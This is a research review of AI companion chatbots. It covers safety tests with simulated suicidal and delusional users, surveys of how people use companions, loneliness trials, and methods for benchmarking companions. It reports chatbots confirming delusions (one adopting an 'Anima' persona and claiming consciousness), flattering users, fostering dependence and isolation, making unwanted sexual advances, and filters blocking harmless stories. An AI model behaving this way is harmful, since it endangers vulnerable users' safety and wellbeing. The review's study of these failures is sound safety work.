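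Character.AI did worse than Replika in the same scenarios, with 35.7% of its replies judged harmful. Juneja and Lomidze used popular boyfriend and girlfriend characters and avoided the platform's many deliberately toxic ones, so those can't explain the result. The two services handled risky intentions about equally badly. They differed most clearly in supportive replies to harmful beliefs, such as a user's conviction that they deserved no help. On Character.AI, 34.6% of these replies were harmful, compared with 13.8% on Replika.

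This study didn't test general assistants, so it can't show that companions mirror people more than ChatGPT does. Its overall rates also depend on which scenarios it used. Replika would have appeared much safer if more of the simulated users had been anxious.

### Why Replika passed one suicide test and failed the other

Juneja and Lomidze found that only two of Replika's roughly 64 replies in two suicide scenarios were harmful. Liao and colleagues found that 76.7% of Replika's conversations with suicidal users contained at least five harmful behaviors. These results conflict much less than they appear to.

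One study counts replies and the other counts conversations, which have many chances to go wrong. If 6.2% of replies are harmful, and each reply is independent, the chance of at least one in a 20-turn conversation is

1 − (1 − 0.062)²⁰ ≈ 72%

A low rate per reply can therefore still mean a high rate per conversation. This can't explain the whole difference, because 20 replies at that rate would contain only one or two harmful ones on average, while Replika averaged 12 flags.

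The studies also use similar names for different situations. In Juneja and Lomidze's scenario for "active" suicidal thoughts, the user believes others would be better off without them but has no plan. Liao and colleagues' 13-year-old says almost the same thing in the milder of their two conditions. Replika did worst in conversations where the user had a plan, which the earlier study did not include. Replika's thoughts-only conversations, which averaged about six flags, are the fairer comparison.

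Juneja and Lomidze would not consider even those six flags all harmful. About 2.5 of them were for minimising or deflecting, which includes abruptly changing the subject. Juneja and Lomidze call a change of subject "redirection" and usually judged it harmless. If a user says they feel worthless and Replika asks about their day, Liao and colleagues could count the reply as a failure, while Juneja and Lomidze could count it as a success. Juneja and Lomidze's view is reasonable for mild sadness, but Liao and colleagues' seems right when someone has just disclosed suicidal thoughts.

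The settings also differed. Juneja and Lomidze tested romantic companions after a period of friendly conversation, apparently in 2025, while Liao and colleagues tested Replika with users from Singapore in mid-2026. Replika may have changed its model or filters between the studies, and outsiders have no version number to check.

The most important difference between the two studies is sample size. The percentages imply 32 replies in each of Juneja and Lomidze's suicide scenarios, or one conversation with each of the two depressed users. Their near-zero rate therefore rests on four conversations, against 120 in MIRROR-Eval. It also contrasts with their results across all scenarios, in which the depressed users stated a risky intention 28 times and 21 of Replika's replies were harmful. In both studies, Replika responds better to users who feel bad than to users who intend to act on those feelings.

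### A delusional user with a long history

Twenty turns is still short for a conversation with a companion chatbot, and neither study shows what happens after a hundred. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), mainly at the City University of New York and King's College London, tested longer conversation histories. They questioned five research models through a developer interface with no system prompt.

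One of the researchers first spent 116 turns in ChatGPT playing Lee, a depressed and isolated man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. GPT-5 Instant went along with him, and by the end it had adopted the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and become his partner in collecting evidence. A general assistant had come to act much like a companion during the conversation, although nobody had given it a character card.

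The researchers then gave this transcript to each of the five models as if it were the model's own past conversation. Each model answered 12 prompts with no history, with the first 50 turns, and with all 116 turns. It also answered four more prompts with the full history. The prompts covered topics such as stopping medication, cutting off family and falling in love with the AI. Human raters scored the answers from 0 to 3 for risky behavior, such as confirming the delusion, and for safe behavior, such as questioning it or suggesting outside help.

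| Model | Mean risk | Mean safety | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | Little change; already risky with no history |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79 at 50 turns, then fell to 2.47 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 at 50 turns, then levelled off |

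The same conversation history made two models more dangerous and two safer. With no history, GPT-5.2 sometimes treated Lee's ideas as philosophy or metaphor, which is a fair reading of one odd message. After 50 turns there were grounds for concern, and the model refused to help him design experiments to test the simulation. After all 116 turns, it quoted his earlier statement that the model was the only part of reality he was sure of. When he asked for a letter explaining the simulation to his family, it drafted one asking them for help.

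Gemini often tried to protect Lee without challenging his delusion. For example, it urged him to keep taking his medication, but said that this would help him catalogue glitches in the simulation. The advice was good, but the reason Gemini gave for it depended on a false belief that Gemini had confirmed. If Lee later decided that the simulation wanted him off the medication, that reason would no longer persuade him to take it.

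Claude usually stopped, said that it wasn't Anima, and apologised for having gone along with the story. Nicholls and colleagues think this may make the change feel less like a betrayal, though they didn't test it on real people. But breaking character would be unwelcome in a companion product, where users have often paid for a consistent persona. Even Claude sometimes resumed the Anima persona after 116 turns, though it still urged Lee to seek help.

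The safer models could become more cautious only because the full transcript, about 30,000 tokens, was in their context. A companion service with an 8,000-token window would have dropped most of it, including many of the remarks that made GPT-5.2 more cautious, but kept the character card. With such a short window, even a safer model might not become more cautious as the conversation continued.

Results for long histories are less encouraging when the conversations are real. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed excerpts from the chats of 18 people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, and recorded how newer models replied. GPT-5.4, a later model than the one Nicholls and colleagues tested, reinforced delusions more often when it could see more of the earlier conversation. In one analysis, adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate of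 failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%.

The two findings may be compatible. Nicholls and colleagues saw the improvement between no history and 50 turns, after which GPT-5.2 levelled off and Claude got slightly worse. Moore and colleagues usually started with some of the conversation already visible, then added as many as several hundred messages. A model may need some history to detect that something is wrong, then gradually become less independent as the conversation grows. Companion users, who can build up months of history, would mostly be in the later stage, where independence declines.

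General models have nonetheless improved. GPT-5.4 reinforced delusions in 15.6% of its replies to these excerpts, compared with about 50% for GPT-4o. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations and found leading models far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions. Most would still help with a farewell note when the user's distress should have been obvious. Developers train assistants to complete ordinary tasks, and a request for writing help looks like one.

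These studies produced similar rankings. *SimAI* (2026) applied Nicholls and colleagues' scoring to conversations with 42 simulated users and also found Claude Opus 4.5 the least risky, GPT-4o the most, and Gemini 3 Pro in between. Grok did badly as a research model in the delusion study and as a consumer product in MIRROR-Eval, while Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5 models did well in both. The versions and tests differed, and developer interfaces can behave differently from the apps, which is why *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) set out to compare them directly. Still, the agreement suggests that much of the difference between general assistants comes from the models themselves. Nobody has published a comparison for Character.AI or Replika in which the same simulated users talk to both the app and its underlying model.

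## How people use companions and what it does to them

Tests with simulated users can show how a companion responds to someone in crisis, but not how often real people have such conversations or whether a month of ordinary use leaves them better or worse off. Researchers have studied these questions using donated chats, surveys and trials. Several of the best trials used ChatGPT or a chatbot built for the experiment, so it is unclear how far their results apply to Character.AI or Replika.

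### Time spent

Character.AI's chief executive said in the company's bankruptcy case that average use was about two hours a day. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) cites two earlier company figures, about two hours and 75 minutes. The difference may come from how the company calculates the average. Someone who chats for two hours on five days of a 30-day month averages 120 minutes a day over the days they chat, but 20 minutes a day over the whole month.

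People seem to spend much more time with companion chatbots than with assistants. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and wellbeing, reports that companion users spend nearly four times as long chatting as users of other chatbots such as ChatGPT. The figure is second-hand, but a large gap is plausible.

Records of real chats give a better idea of how long conversations last. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected 4,664 sessions from 237 adults who use Character.AI, with 464,687 messages in total, or about 100 per session. But on Chai, half of all conversations on one day in 2022 had ten messages or fewer. Chai's figure includes people who tried a character and left at once, while people who donate their chats to researchers are probably keener than most users.

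De Freitas and colleagues' *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) analyses 3,201 conversations from another companion app. In about 5% of them, the user explicitly said they were lonely. These conversations had a median length of 23 minutes, compared with 10 for the rest. Lonely people may talk for longer, or people may need a long conversation before they admit to being lonely.

### What people talk about

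In the donated Character.AI chats, emotional and social support came up in 80.3% of sessions, romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0%, and dark or risky role-play in 30.7%. A caption in the paper suggests that these percentages cover only companionship-related sessions. The categories overlap, since a character can comfort the user during a romantic role-play.

The equivalent figures for assistants are very small. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 1.9% of messages in OpenAI's analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. It also cites an Anthropic study of Claude as evidence that social use is a small fraction of the total.

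It would be wrong to compare 80.3% with 1.9% directly, because one counts sessions and the other counts messages. If 1.9% of messages were personal and they were scattered at random, the chance of finding at least one in a session of 100 messages would be

1 − (1 − 0.019)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 85%

Personal messages cluster in a few conversations, so they must make up a much smaller share of ChatGPT sessions than of messages. Zhao and colleagues found that relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the conversations they collected from ChatGPT users. That is a fairer comparison, and the gap is still very large.

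eSafety asked Australian children directly in its survey. Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to machines*, give the detailed results.

| What children had used it for | Assistant users | Companion users |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice, such as about health | 46% | 28% |
| Talking about feelings or challenges | 20% | 23% |
| Hanging out or chatting about interests | 15% | 25% |
| Role play | 10% | 25% |
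| Flirting, romance or dating (teenagers only) | 5% | 21% |

The companion figures are rough because they come from only 77 children. They suggest that children who use companions are more likely than those who use assistants to do so for role play and romance, but about equally likely to discuss their feelings with the chatbot. Because far more children use assistants, about 16% of all the children surveyed had discussed their feelings with an assistant, compared with about 2% with a companion.

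### Who the users are

Character.AI's most visible fans are mostly teenagers. Blake and colleagues read 4,172 introductions that users had posted on the company's official server on Discord, a chat service for online communities. Half of the introductions gave an age between 13 and 17, which is about 74% of those that gave an age at all. Women outnumbered men, and 27% of the introductions used pronouns that the researchers classed as non-binary. The posts date from before Character.AI closed open-ended chat to under-18s. People who introduce themselves to other fans also aren't typical users.

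Some companion users are more vulnerable than average. Herbert and colleagues found that 17% of children with a diagnosed mental health condition had used a companion, compared with 7% of children without a disability or diagnosis. Among adults on Character.AI, Zhang and colleagues found that people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to say they used it mainly for companionship.

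Loneliness seems to matter much more on some services than on others. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues found mentions of it in 19.5% of Replika's app store reviews, 1.7% of Chai's and 0.4% of ChatGPT's. However, users may be reviewing what an app advertises, and lonely people use assistants too. *Digital Companionship* (2025), which surveyed users of Replika and ChatGPT, reports a surprising overlap in personality and mental health between the two groups.

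### Why one survey found 72% and another 8%

Common Sense Media found in 2025 that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion. eSafety found in early 2026 that only 8% of Australian children had, though it puts the share who had used either a companion or an assistant at 79%.

The two surveys measured different things. Common Sense Media described companions as digital friends or characters for personal conversation, a definition that could include ChatGPT or Claude when people used them that way. eSafety showed children a list of named apps, asked which they had ever used, and then sorted the apps by how companies market them. A child who confides in ChatGPT every night therefore counts as an assistant user in eSafety's survey but could count as a companion user in Common Sense Media's.

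Even with eSafety's rule, some apps are hard to classify. eSafety counts Snapchat's My AI and Grok as assistants, although Grok's app includes the flirtatious character Ani. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) lists My AI as a companion service.

eSafety's own data can show how much the definition matters. Of the children who had used either kind of chatbot, 54% had used one for a personal or social purpose. As a share of all children, that is

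0.79 × 0.54 ≈ 43%

Counting personal use instead of companion apps raises the Australian figure from 8% to 43%, which closes a little over half of the gap with the American figure. Age explains very little of the original difference, since only 10% of Australian teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used a companion app. Some American teenagers may have counted an ordinary chat with ChatGPT as companion use. Some Australian children may also have hidden their use, because eSafety recruited them through their parents. Only 43% of companion users' parents knew that their child had used one.

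"Ever used" also includes children who tried an app once. In the four weeks before eSafety's survey, 4% of children had used a companion. Common Sense Media found that more than half of American teenagers used companions at least a few times a month, so the gap between the two surveys is even wider for regular use. But regular use isn't necessarily emotional, since *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that only 12% of the 1,060 teenagers in the American survey used companions for emotional support.

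British adults show the same pattern. Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 of them and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% of them weekly and 4% daily. Most had used a general assistant, and only 5% had used a product designed for companionship. The 8% figure from Australia is therefore suitable for estimating how many children a rule about companion apps would reach, but it greatly understates how many children talk to AI about personal matters.

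### Relief after a conversation

The clearest evidence of benefit comes from experiments that measured loneliness just before and after a chat. In 2023, De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned people to different 15-minute activities, including chatting with a cheerful, talkative companion built on GPT-3. The table shows average loneliness on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Activity | People analysed | Before | After |
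|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The companion reduced loneliness about as much as a human did, but the human was a stranger doing a paid online task, so this doesn't show that a companion is as good as a friend. The drop in loneliness after watching YouTube wasn't statistically significant, though with 37 people the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The researchers excluded about half of the original participants, mostly for misunderstanding a question, but got similar results with them included.

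A week-long follow-up used a GPT-4 chatbot with a memory of earlier chats. The 314 people who completed the chatbot condition chatted for 15 minutes a day, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. Across the week, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it, a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations. After chatting, people were about 5.5 points less lonely than the comparison group.

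The relief did not seem to build up over the week. Loneliness fell gradually in both groups, and no faster among the people with a companion. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that answering a daily question about loneliness may have helped both groups. The comparison group also had no 15-minute activity, so some of the companion's benefit could have come from doing something pleasant. The study is good evidence that a friendly chatbot can make people feel less lonely for a while, but not that they become less lonely in general.

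### Trials lasting several weeks

Longer trials have mostly failed to find a lasting benefit. In Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that, across the trial's 183 participants, the companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. This is some evidence that companions are not inherently addictive, although people assigned a companion may care less about it than people who chose one.

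The same review cites a six-week trial with students that found gains, but that trial was about AI for mental health. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a broader review, also rates the evidence for structured therapy chatbots as stronger than that for companions. Good results from a chatbot that teaches coping skills don't show that companions are good for people.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a larger trial of ChatGPT by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages over four weeks. The researchers assigned participants to different modes, such as text or voice, and different kinds of conversation. They measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect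 on these outcomes.

Much of the news coverage focused on a different result. Fortune (2025) quotes the researchers' original abstract as saying that higher daily use correlated with more loneliness and dependence and with less socialising. The researchers asked for at least five minutes of use a day and let participants choose how much more to do, so heavy use wasn't randomly assigned, and lonely people may have chosen to chat more. The trial also gave everyone a chatbot, so it couldn't test whether using one was better than not using one.

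### Making one chatbot warmer than another

Kirk and colleagues tested the effects of a model seeking a relationship with the user, which is closer to what distinguishes a companion from an assistant. They steered an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, with a vector for this trait, similar to a persona vector. Adding the vector made the model joke, express emotion, claim experiences and show interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. Each of the 2,028 British adults in the study talked to one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

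People found the warmer versions more engaging at first, by 11 points out of 100, but the advantage had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Attachment grew, however, with participants becoming sadder about conversations ending as the weeks went on, and this sadness increased faster with the warmer versions. People who had talked to the warmer versions were also more interested in having an AI companion in future, by about 6 points.

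The warmer models improved people's mood slightly more than the colder ones right after a chat, by 2.5 points. After a month, the estimated difference in emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a very small average effect in either direction. Social health did not differ significantly either.

Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants increasingly wanted the chatbot while liking it less, a pattern that can occur in addiction. For every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. When the warm model also discussed emotional topics rather than politics, the increase was one additional person in 11. The pattern is based on people's ratings, so this doesn't mean that one person in 11 became addicted.

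Some of the results should also worry developers of general assistants. Attachment and appeal were highest at a moderate level of warmth, and the most intense version put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway to that peak. Giving the chatbot a memory had almost no effect on appeal or psychological health, even though participants noticed it. Companion companies sell memory as a way to deepen relationships, and legislators have restricted it for children, so the result is surprising and deserves a longer test.

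The trial may understate the effects of using a companion service. Its participants chatted for at most 50 minutes a week, while the average Character.AI user spends about 14 hours a week. They were also a cross-section of the public and hadn't chosen a character they loved. The results are reassuring about brief use by ordinary adults, but they provide little evidence about how a year with an AI partner affects someone.

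### Taking the chatbot away

In a 2026 trial, Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. They enforced this by blocking more than 30 assistants.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. A change of that size would move someone at the median for loneliness to about the 46th percentile. The two-week group also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Overall wellbeing, mood and working hours did not change significantly.

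The participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so losing emotional support from it can't explain much of the result. Some described asking friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would have put to an AI. The trial therefore suggests that an assistant can slightly increase loneliness without acting as a companion, because it replaces conversations with other people, such as asking a colleague how to fix a spreadsheet.

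Two weeks after the trial ended, the effect on loneliness was slightly larger, at 0.16 standard deviations. Only 442 people answered that survey, and usage records showed no significant difference in ChatGPT use between the groups by then, so it isn't clear why the benefit would have lasted. All the participants also knew what they had given up and had agreed to give it up for money. Some may have expected to feel better, or made an effort to see people because they were in a study about giving up AI.

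The results of the short experiments and this trial can both be right, since a chat may relieve loneliness for an hour while regular use replaces some of the human contact that prevents it. But taking away a companion might not have the same effect as taking away ChatGPT. For an isolated person, the companion may be the main source of conversation, and Replika's users reacted to losing features with something close to grief.

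### Lonely users and heavy use

Surveys include the devoted users whom trials miss, but it is hard to separate cause from self-selection in their results. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. Those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing, with a coefficient of −0.48 after adjustment for overall intensity of use, age, gender and relationship status. More intensive use in general was associated with higher wellbeing (+0.27), so the survey doesn't support a simple claim that more chatting is worse.

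The link between companionship use and lower wellbeing was stronger among people who said they disclosed more to their characters. This could mean that confiding in a chatbot makes people worse off, or that people with more problems have more to confide. The measure of wellbeing makes these explanations harder to tell apart, because three of its six questions are about loneliness, belonging and support. If people seek companionship from a chatbot because they are lonely or lack belonging and support, they will have low scores even if the app helps them.

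*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Initial use did not directly predict wellbeing a year later. There was a weak indirect link (coefficients of −0.02 to −0.03), because people who began as heavy users tended to remain so, and those who were still heavy users had lower wellbeing.

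Heavy users also spent less time with people in person, which accounted for part of the link. But the second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing at the same time. Someone who lost a job or a partner during the year might have become unhappy, stopped going out and started using the chatbot more, which would produce the same pattern. A third survey could help show which change came first.

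The study also lost 63% of its participants, which is another serious problem. Many had left the survey website, and people who used Character.AI most intensively at the start were less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for this, but no adjustment can show what happened to the missing heavy users. The study would understate the harm if some had become too absorbed or unwell to answer surveys, and the benefit if others had made friends and lost interest.

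Together with the trials, this evidence makes a large average effect on wellbeing, good or bad, unlikely, at least over a few weeks. A few people could still be strongly affected. If one user in 100 got much worse and the other 99 didn't change, a trial of a few hundred people would probably not detect it.

### What young users get out of it

Blake and colleagues also analysed 148 posts in which young people described how they used Character.AI. Much of this use was play. Teenagers ran stories with several characters at once, rewrote scenes from games and anime, and insulted bully characters to see how they would react. One had written a three-book story about a half-cursed spirit. Others said chatting had improved their writing or given them ideas for stories to publish elsewhere.

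Few of them described one lasting relationship. They changed favourites as their interests changed, much as they would with television shows. At least 59% of the under-18s who introduced themselves had made their own character. For a teenager like this, two hours on Character.AI may be more like two hours of gaming or writing than two hours of talking to a partner.

Some users turned to what they called comfort bots to cope with break-ups, period pain, moving house or exams. Others chose sad or cruel characters so that they could cry or get angry. Several complained that villain characters kept developing morals. A safety test would probably mark some of these characters' replies as harmful, even though these users wanted an upsetting story.

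Young users also complained about behavior they hadn't asked for. One played a 16-year-old girl seeking comfort from her foster father, and the chatbot playing him kept trying to touch her. Others said that characters written as siblings turned romantic, or that characters ignored a user's sexuality. The argument that users choose dark fiction doesn't apply to these cases, because these users had chosen something else. Some of them also found that filters blocked a punch or a dragon attack in harmless stories, even though the platform failed to stop unwanted sexual advances.

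These accounts are good evidence that some users benefit, but they don't show how common the benefits are. People on a fan server like the product, and someone who quit because it was hurting them is unlikely to post there. Young people can also be right that a character comforted them but not know whether calling a friend would have been better for them.

### When the same reply does more harm

The harm a reply does to a real user depends partly on how much they trust the character and whether they have anyone else to ask, but safety tests count a harmful reply the same whoever receives it. Replika told one simulated user that they didn't need anyone else. A new user might laugh at that, while someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year and has stopped seeing friends might take it as advice from the person who knows them best.

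Kirk and colleagues' trial measured reliance, which included acting on the chatbot's advice. In the first week, people who discussed emotional topics scored 7 points higher on reliance than people who discussed politics. By the fourth week, the gap was 10 points. The chatbot's advice therefore seems to gain influence as personal conversations continue. Testing whether attached users are also more likely to follow harmful advice would require giving them such advice, which no ethics board should allow.

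Heavy users also have more chances to receive a harmful reply. At one reply a minute, someone who chats for two hours a day gets 43,800 replies a year. If one in 1,000 were harmful, that person would get about 44 harmful replies a year. At the same rate, someone who asks an assistant ten questions a day would get fewer than four. Two products with identical scores on a safety test could therefore expose their typical users to very different numbers of harmful replies.

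The people who confide most also bring up the most dangerous subjects. In the donated chats with high self-disclosure, Zhang and colleagues found emotional distress in 61% of conversations and suicidal thoughts in 18%. Many of the crises that researchers simulate therefore also occur in real use, with users who already trust the character.

Zhang and colleagues argue from their year-long study that some of the risk doesn't show up in individual exchanges. A companion's "I'm always here" can be comforting on a bad evening. If it says so every evening to someone who is gradually giving up on other people, the replies can add up to harm, even though no single one is harmful enough for a filter to catch. But trust in a companion can also make good advice more effective. When one young user in Blake and colleagues' study was feeling low, their favourite character told them to talk to a friend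 at school.

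## How to test a companion product rather than its model

Testing the full service is a better way to estimate how often a companion gives harmful replies than questioning the underlying model directly, which is easiest but leaves out everything the service adds. Such a test can still mislead if its conversations are too short, its characters are unrepresentative or its judge is unreliable.

### What tests of a bare model can measure

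In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) tested how models respond when a user treats them as a friend or partner. From 53 detailed posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, they identified user behaviors such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people. Three open models then wrote 368 messages showing 31 of these behaviors, and four other models answered each message once. An LLM judge rated whether each answer reinforced companionship, for example by claiming human feelings or prolonging the chat, or maintained a boundary, for example by encouraging the user to talk to other people.

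All four models reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 did so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. When users expressed love or friendship, Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to correct those who treated it as a person. But when users disclosed a vulnerability such as grief, it maintained fewer boundaries than Phi-4 or OpenAI's o3-mini.

INTIMA's scores measure the style of a chatbot's replies, not harm. INTIMA can count a follow-up question as an attempt to retain the user, but a grieving person may need that question. A companion product also has to reinforce companionship to some extent to serve its purpose.

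The original test used a single judge. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reused the test's categories with three judges, who gave three different ratings in about 1.57% of cases. That figure leaves out cases in which one judge disagreed with the other two, so it is weaker evidence of agreement than it may seem.

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models against a code of conduct they wrote after consulting psychologists and safety staff at AI companies. Under the code, a chatbot should disclose that it is an AI when the user seems to think otherwise. It shouldn't invent a personal life, flatter the user, present itself as a replacement for people or use hooks to keep the conversation going. The researchers searched 3.2 million shared ChatGPT conversations for opening messages likely to lead a chatbot to break these rules. The final set has 322 real messages, 647 rewritten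 ones and 3,147 checks, each applying one rule to one message.

Grok 4.7 broke the rules least often, in 13.8% of the checks. Grok 3, released 19 months earlier, broke them most often, in 67.3%. Individual verdicts are less stable than these averages. In a small side test, rewording a message without changing its meaning reversed 21.9% of the verdicts. The reversals went in both directions about equally often, so they should mostly cancel out over thousands of checks.

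An adult can override most of these rules by asking for role-play, and the researchers filtered out extensive role-play requests. That is sensible for an assistant, but people use character platforms mainly for role-play, so it is unclear which rules should apply there. A pirate captain character, for example, needs an invented personal life. However, the code does require chatbots to break character when a user shows signs of dependence, and a tester could reasonably apply that rule to the pirate captain too.

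Both tests used models with no persona, saved memories, product filters or account history. Huang and colleagues also left out notifications, time limits and long-term use. These omissions can matter a lot. Grok 4.3 broke the rules modestly more often than GPT-5.5, in about 38% of the checks compared with 27%. But when simulated suicidal users talked to the consumer products in MIRROR-Eval, Grok 4.3 had about five times as many conversations with at least five harmful behaviors as GPT-5.5. The subject, conversation length and product layer all differed, so it is hard to tell which widened the gap. Whatever the cause, good behavior in an opening message is a poor guide to how a product treats someone in crisis.

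### Letting the conversation run

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind MIRROR-Eval, measured how much a short test misses. The researchers created 1,300 scenarios, each with a simulated user, a matching companion character and a situation likely to draw out one kind of harm. The harms included encouragement of self-harm, manipulation and infidelity to the user. Ten general models played the characters from character cards. The researchers instructed the simulated user to push for the harmful behavior, but gave the model playing the character only its card and the dialogue so far.

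On average, 9.8% of one-turn dialogues were unsafe, compared with 19.7% at three turns, 25.1% at five and 28.1% at seven. Of the unsafe seven-turn dialogues, 83.58% became unsafe only after the first turn, so a one-turn test would have missed them.

A longer dialogue has more chances to go wrong, so this doesn't mean the models got steadily worse as they talked. The table shows when the unsafe seven-turn dialogues first failed. The last column uses these shares to estimate the risk per turn for a dialogue that had been safe until then.

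| Turn | Share of unsafe dialogues that first failed here | Approximate risk per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4% | 4.6% |
| 2–3 | 40.0% | 6.1% |
| 4–5 | 27.6% | 4.7% |
| 6–7 | 15.9% | 3.0% |

The risk peaked at the second and third turns and then fell, partly because the weakest models and most provocative scenarios had already failed. The first turn was about half as risky in a seven-turn dialogue as in a one-turn dialogue (4.6% against 9.8%), probably because the simulated user raised the subject more gradually when it had more turns. A test's length can therefore change the simulated user's behavior as well as the chatbot's.

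Conversation length can also change how models rank on safety. When Huang and colleagues continued some of their conversations for up to five turns, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from sixth place to fourteenth, mainly because it flattered users and imitated casual human speech much more often in later replies.

Seven turns is still very short for a test of a companion. In the advocacy groups' test of therapist characters, the worst medication advice came only after more than 90 messages. A test should also be long enough for early messages to drop out of the context window. The simulated user could mention an eating disorder in the third message, chat about something else for 100 messages and then ask for diet tips. Repeating this over several days would show whether the service had saved the disclosure and whether the character used it well.

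### Which characters and questions to count

A platform's unsafe response rate depends on how the tester counts its characters. Giving every character equal weight shows how the average character behaves. To estimate how the average conversation goes, the tester has to weight each character by its share of conversations:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here u is a character's unsafe response rate and w is that character's share of all conversations, so the weights add up to 1. The numbers in this example are invented.

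| Character | Share of conversations | Unsafe response rate | Contribution to the weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia boss | 70% | 80% | 56 points |
| Best friend | 25% | 60% | 15 points |
| Librarian | 5% | 40% | 2 points |

The plain average is 60%, but the weighted rate is 73% because most people talk to the mafia boss. The weighted rate may well be higher than the plain average on real platforms too, since popular characters were less safe than randomly chosen ones on most of the platforms Wei and colleagues tested.

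Many platforms display how many messages each character has received, which gives outsiders rough weights. These lifetime totals favour old characters over newer popular ones. A tester could also pick characters at random, with probability proportional to their message counts, and take the plain average of the results. This concentrates testing on characters that people use, but it will miss rare ones that deserve separate testing, such as those based on real killers.

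Testing many characters briefly is usually better than testing a few at length, because answers from the same character resemble each other. If each character gives m answers and the correlation between them is ρ, then n answers carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, for example, 5,000 answers from 100 characters would be worth only about 1,450.

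The questions need weighting too. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety tests and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of answers that passed or failed. They propose taking into account how often people ask each kind of question:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

Claude 3 Haiku, for example, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. In a set of real ChatGPT conversations, self-harm made up 0.05% of queries and hate or toxicity 0.14%. The formula gives about 11 unrefused self-harm requests per million queries, and about 69 involving hate or toxicity.

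The unsafe response rate would be a better starting point for a companion than one minus the refusal rate, because a character can respond safely without refusing. The tester would also need to weight topics by how often they come up in companion conversations. Weights from ChatGPT would make romance and emotional distress look rare, although they are among the most common subjects in donated Character.AI chats.

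How much a failure matters depends on its severity as well as its frequency. One reply that supplies a suicide method is worse than a thousand rude ones, so it makes sense to report the most serious harms separately. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 tests distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those 36 gave a principled justification for the levels.

### Testing what the user sees

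Most companion apps have no interface that lets outside programs send messages, so Juneja and Lomidze used software that operated the app through a web browser, typing each message and collecting the reply. This is slower than questioning a model directly, but it also tests the service's own memory, filters and hidden instructions. Before testing, they gave each account 40 ordinary exchanges because companions often behave differently towards new users. That history is still very short compared with a year of nightly chats, so a thorough tester would keep some accounts going for months.

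Companies might object to automated accounts. Juneja and Lomidze staggered their sessions and used few accounts. They cite US court rulings and a 2022 Justice Department policy to defend good-faith audits.

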